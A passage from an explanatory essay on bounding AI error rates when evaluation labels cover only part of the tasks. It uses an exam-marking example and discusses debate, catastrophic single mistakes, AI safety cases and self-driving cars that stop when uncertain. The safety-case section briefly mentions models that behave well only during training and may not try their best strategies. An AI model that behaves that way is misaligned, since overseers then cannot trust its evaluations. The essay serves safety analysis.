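| 0 | none measured | 100% | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 3 | 65% | 0.130 | 0.224 |
| 30 | 9 | 49% | 0.099 | 0.193 |
| 100 | 30 | 40% | 0.080 | 0.174 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 33% | 0.066 | 0.160 |

At level 6, the first 10 labels lower the upper end by more than the next 90 do, so even a few expert answers are worth collecting. Level 5 is the next best place to add labels. With only about 10 labels from the worksheets, the upper limit on the error rate there is 55.6 percent. With 100 labels and 20 mistakes, it falls to about 29 percent, which lowers the upper end for the whole exam by about 8 points, compared with 12 points for 100 labels at level 6.

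Labelling also takes less work than review because the labels can be reused. Reviewers must check about 200 level 6 answers for every new exam of 1,000 questions. The school can test each new model on the same 100 labelled problems, as long as they stay out of the model's training data.

These figures assume that the experts can solve every problem in the sample and are always right. Suppose they can solve only 60 of the 100, and the model has 18 of those wrong. The other 40 have no labels, probably because they are hard. The safe course is to count these as errors too, as in the survey with missing answers, which gives 58 errors in 100. The upper limit on the level 6 error rate is then 68 percent, and level 6 can add as much as 0.136.

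Wrong labels have a similar effect. If the school's labels were faulty as often as Epoch AI found FrontierMath's problems to be, 42 of the 100 could be wrong, and the model could have made 72 mistakes instead of the 30 counted. Level 6 could then contribute as much as 0.161 to the bound, so the 100 labels would have lowered it by only about 4 points.

### Problems that nobody can mark

Reviewing an answer and labelling a problem take similar skills. When answers to hard problems can be checked quickly, both take little effort, and the school soon replaces the bound with a measured error rate. For long proofs and research questions, experts may not be able to do either reliably. The bound therefore matters most where labels for hard problems are unavailable, which is also where review is least reliable.

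A school in this position can keep the model away from level 6, accept that up to 29 percent of the exam answers may be wrong, or defend an assumption such as smoothness without labels to test it. The bound gives no reason to prefer one of these options, but it shows how much the school is relying on the assumption. For example, a school that approves the model under a 15 percent error limit is assuming that the model's error rate at level 6 is at most 28 percent.

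Debate between AI systems could help reviewers judge answers that they could not have checked alone, because the opposing system has a reason to point out flaws. According to Buhl and colleagues, experiments have found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack. So far this has not carried over to settings with little or no such difference. If the method worked on hard problems, it would lower the reviewers' miss rate, but the school would still need a way to measure that rate.

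### When one mistake is catastrophic

All of these calculations count every mistake equally. A model with a 5 percent error rate makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 answers. A teacher can tolerate 500 wrong worksheet answers, but if the model recommends drug doses, one of the 500 may kill someone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that a change in rare but consequential cases can matter even when average performance stays stable.

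Measuring loss instead of counting mistakes lets the bound account for the severity of a catastrophe, but it makes the term for uncovered problems very large. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and a catastrophic one has a loss of 10,000, so the largest possible loss, *M*, is 10,000. If one problem in 1,000 is uncovered, counting each uncovered problem at the full loss adds an average of 10 per problem to the bound, ten times the loss from getting every ordinary problem wrong. To reduce this term to 0.05, the uncovered fraction, *u*, would have to be at most 5 in a million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take a sample of about 600,000 target problems with no uncovered problem among them.

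The covered part of the bound is no more reassuring. If a catastrophic mistake occurs once in 100,000 covered problems, 99 percent of samples of 1,000 labels will contain none, and the estimated risk will look small. An average can support a decision about an exam, where mistakes add up gradually, but it is little help in deciding how to oversee a system that can do irreversible damage with one action.

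### Safety cases and self-driving cars

AI developers would be most likely to use this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. A brief search found no safety case that counts test problems outside the training support as errors, but it did not cover the companies' own frameworks, so it is weak evidence that no such safety case exists.

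The debate sketch itself, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute, contains the most similar argument. It concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The safety case has four steps:

1. Training by debate reaches a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
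2. At that point, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the share of mistakes below a limit, *ε*.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with that share of mistakes.

For the last step, Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake leads to the worst possible outcome, because they have no good way to tell where the training signal fails or what the resulting mistakes would do. Counting every test problem outside the training support as an error is also a worst-case assumption, but about how many answers are wrong rather than how much damage each one does.

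The two assumptions can be combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 2,000 actions in a session and *ε* is 1 percent. It could then take up to 20 bad actions, and the safety case holds if an unacceptable outcome would need more than 20. If nobody could defend the 1 percent limit for a fifth of the actions, all 400 of those could be bad, in addition to any errors among the rest.

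The sketch does not need this larger number, because the developers keep training the agent on whatever tasks it meets, using debate instead of an answer key. This depends on the simulated human judge being right about new kinds of task. It also requires a low-stakes setting, where the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between training updates, is small compared with the total value at stake. Where a few mistakes could cause great harm, correcting the agent through further training may come too late. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case would then need guarantees against distribution shift and against models that behave well only during training, which would be much harder to defend. They don't think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet even for the low-stakes case, partly because nobody knows how to ensure that a model tries its best strategies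 during training.

An estimate of *u* could also fit into other work on safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a checklist of weak points, including whether they have critically assessed how reliable and complete their evaluations are. The share of real tasks that an evaluation could never have contained is one measure of completeness. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life. For coverage, that would mean re-estimating *u* whenever the mix of tasks changes.

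Self-driving cars are a natural case for restricting a system to conditions its training covers. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) use them in *Learning When to Stop* to illustrate an extension of PQ learning to sequences of actions, but they do not describe a rule that carmakers or regulators follow. In their example, a car trained only on dry roads meets a blizzard. An ordinary system might attempt a normal turn and crash, while theirs would pull over. Their method collects several driving policies that all reproduce the expert's actions in training, continues while the policies agree, and stops at the first disagreement. If the training and test conditions do not overlap at all, even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine what the expert would do, so the system has to stop.

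The guarantee counts only losses that occur before the system stops. If the car pulls over on an icy road and another car hits it, the guarantee doesn't cover the crash. When a school's system declines a problem, a teacher has to spend time on it, which is easy to budget for. But the harm from stopping a moving car depends on the same unfamiliar conditions that made it stop.
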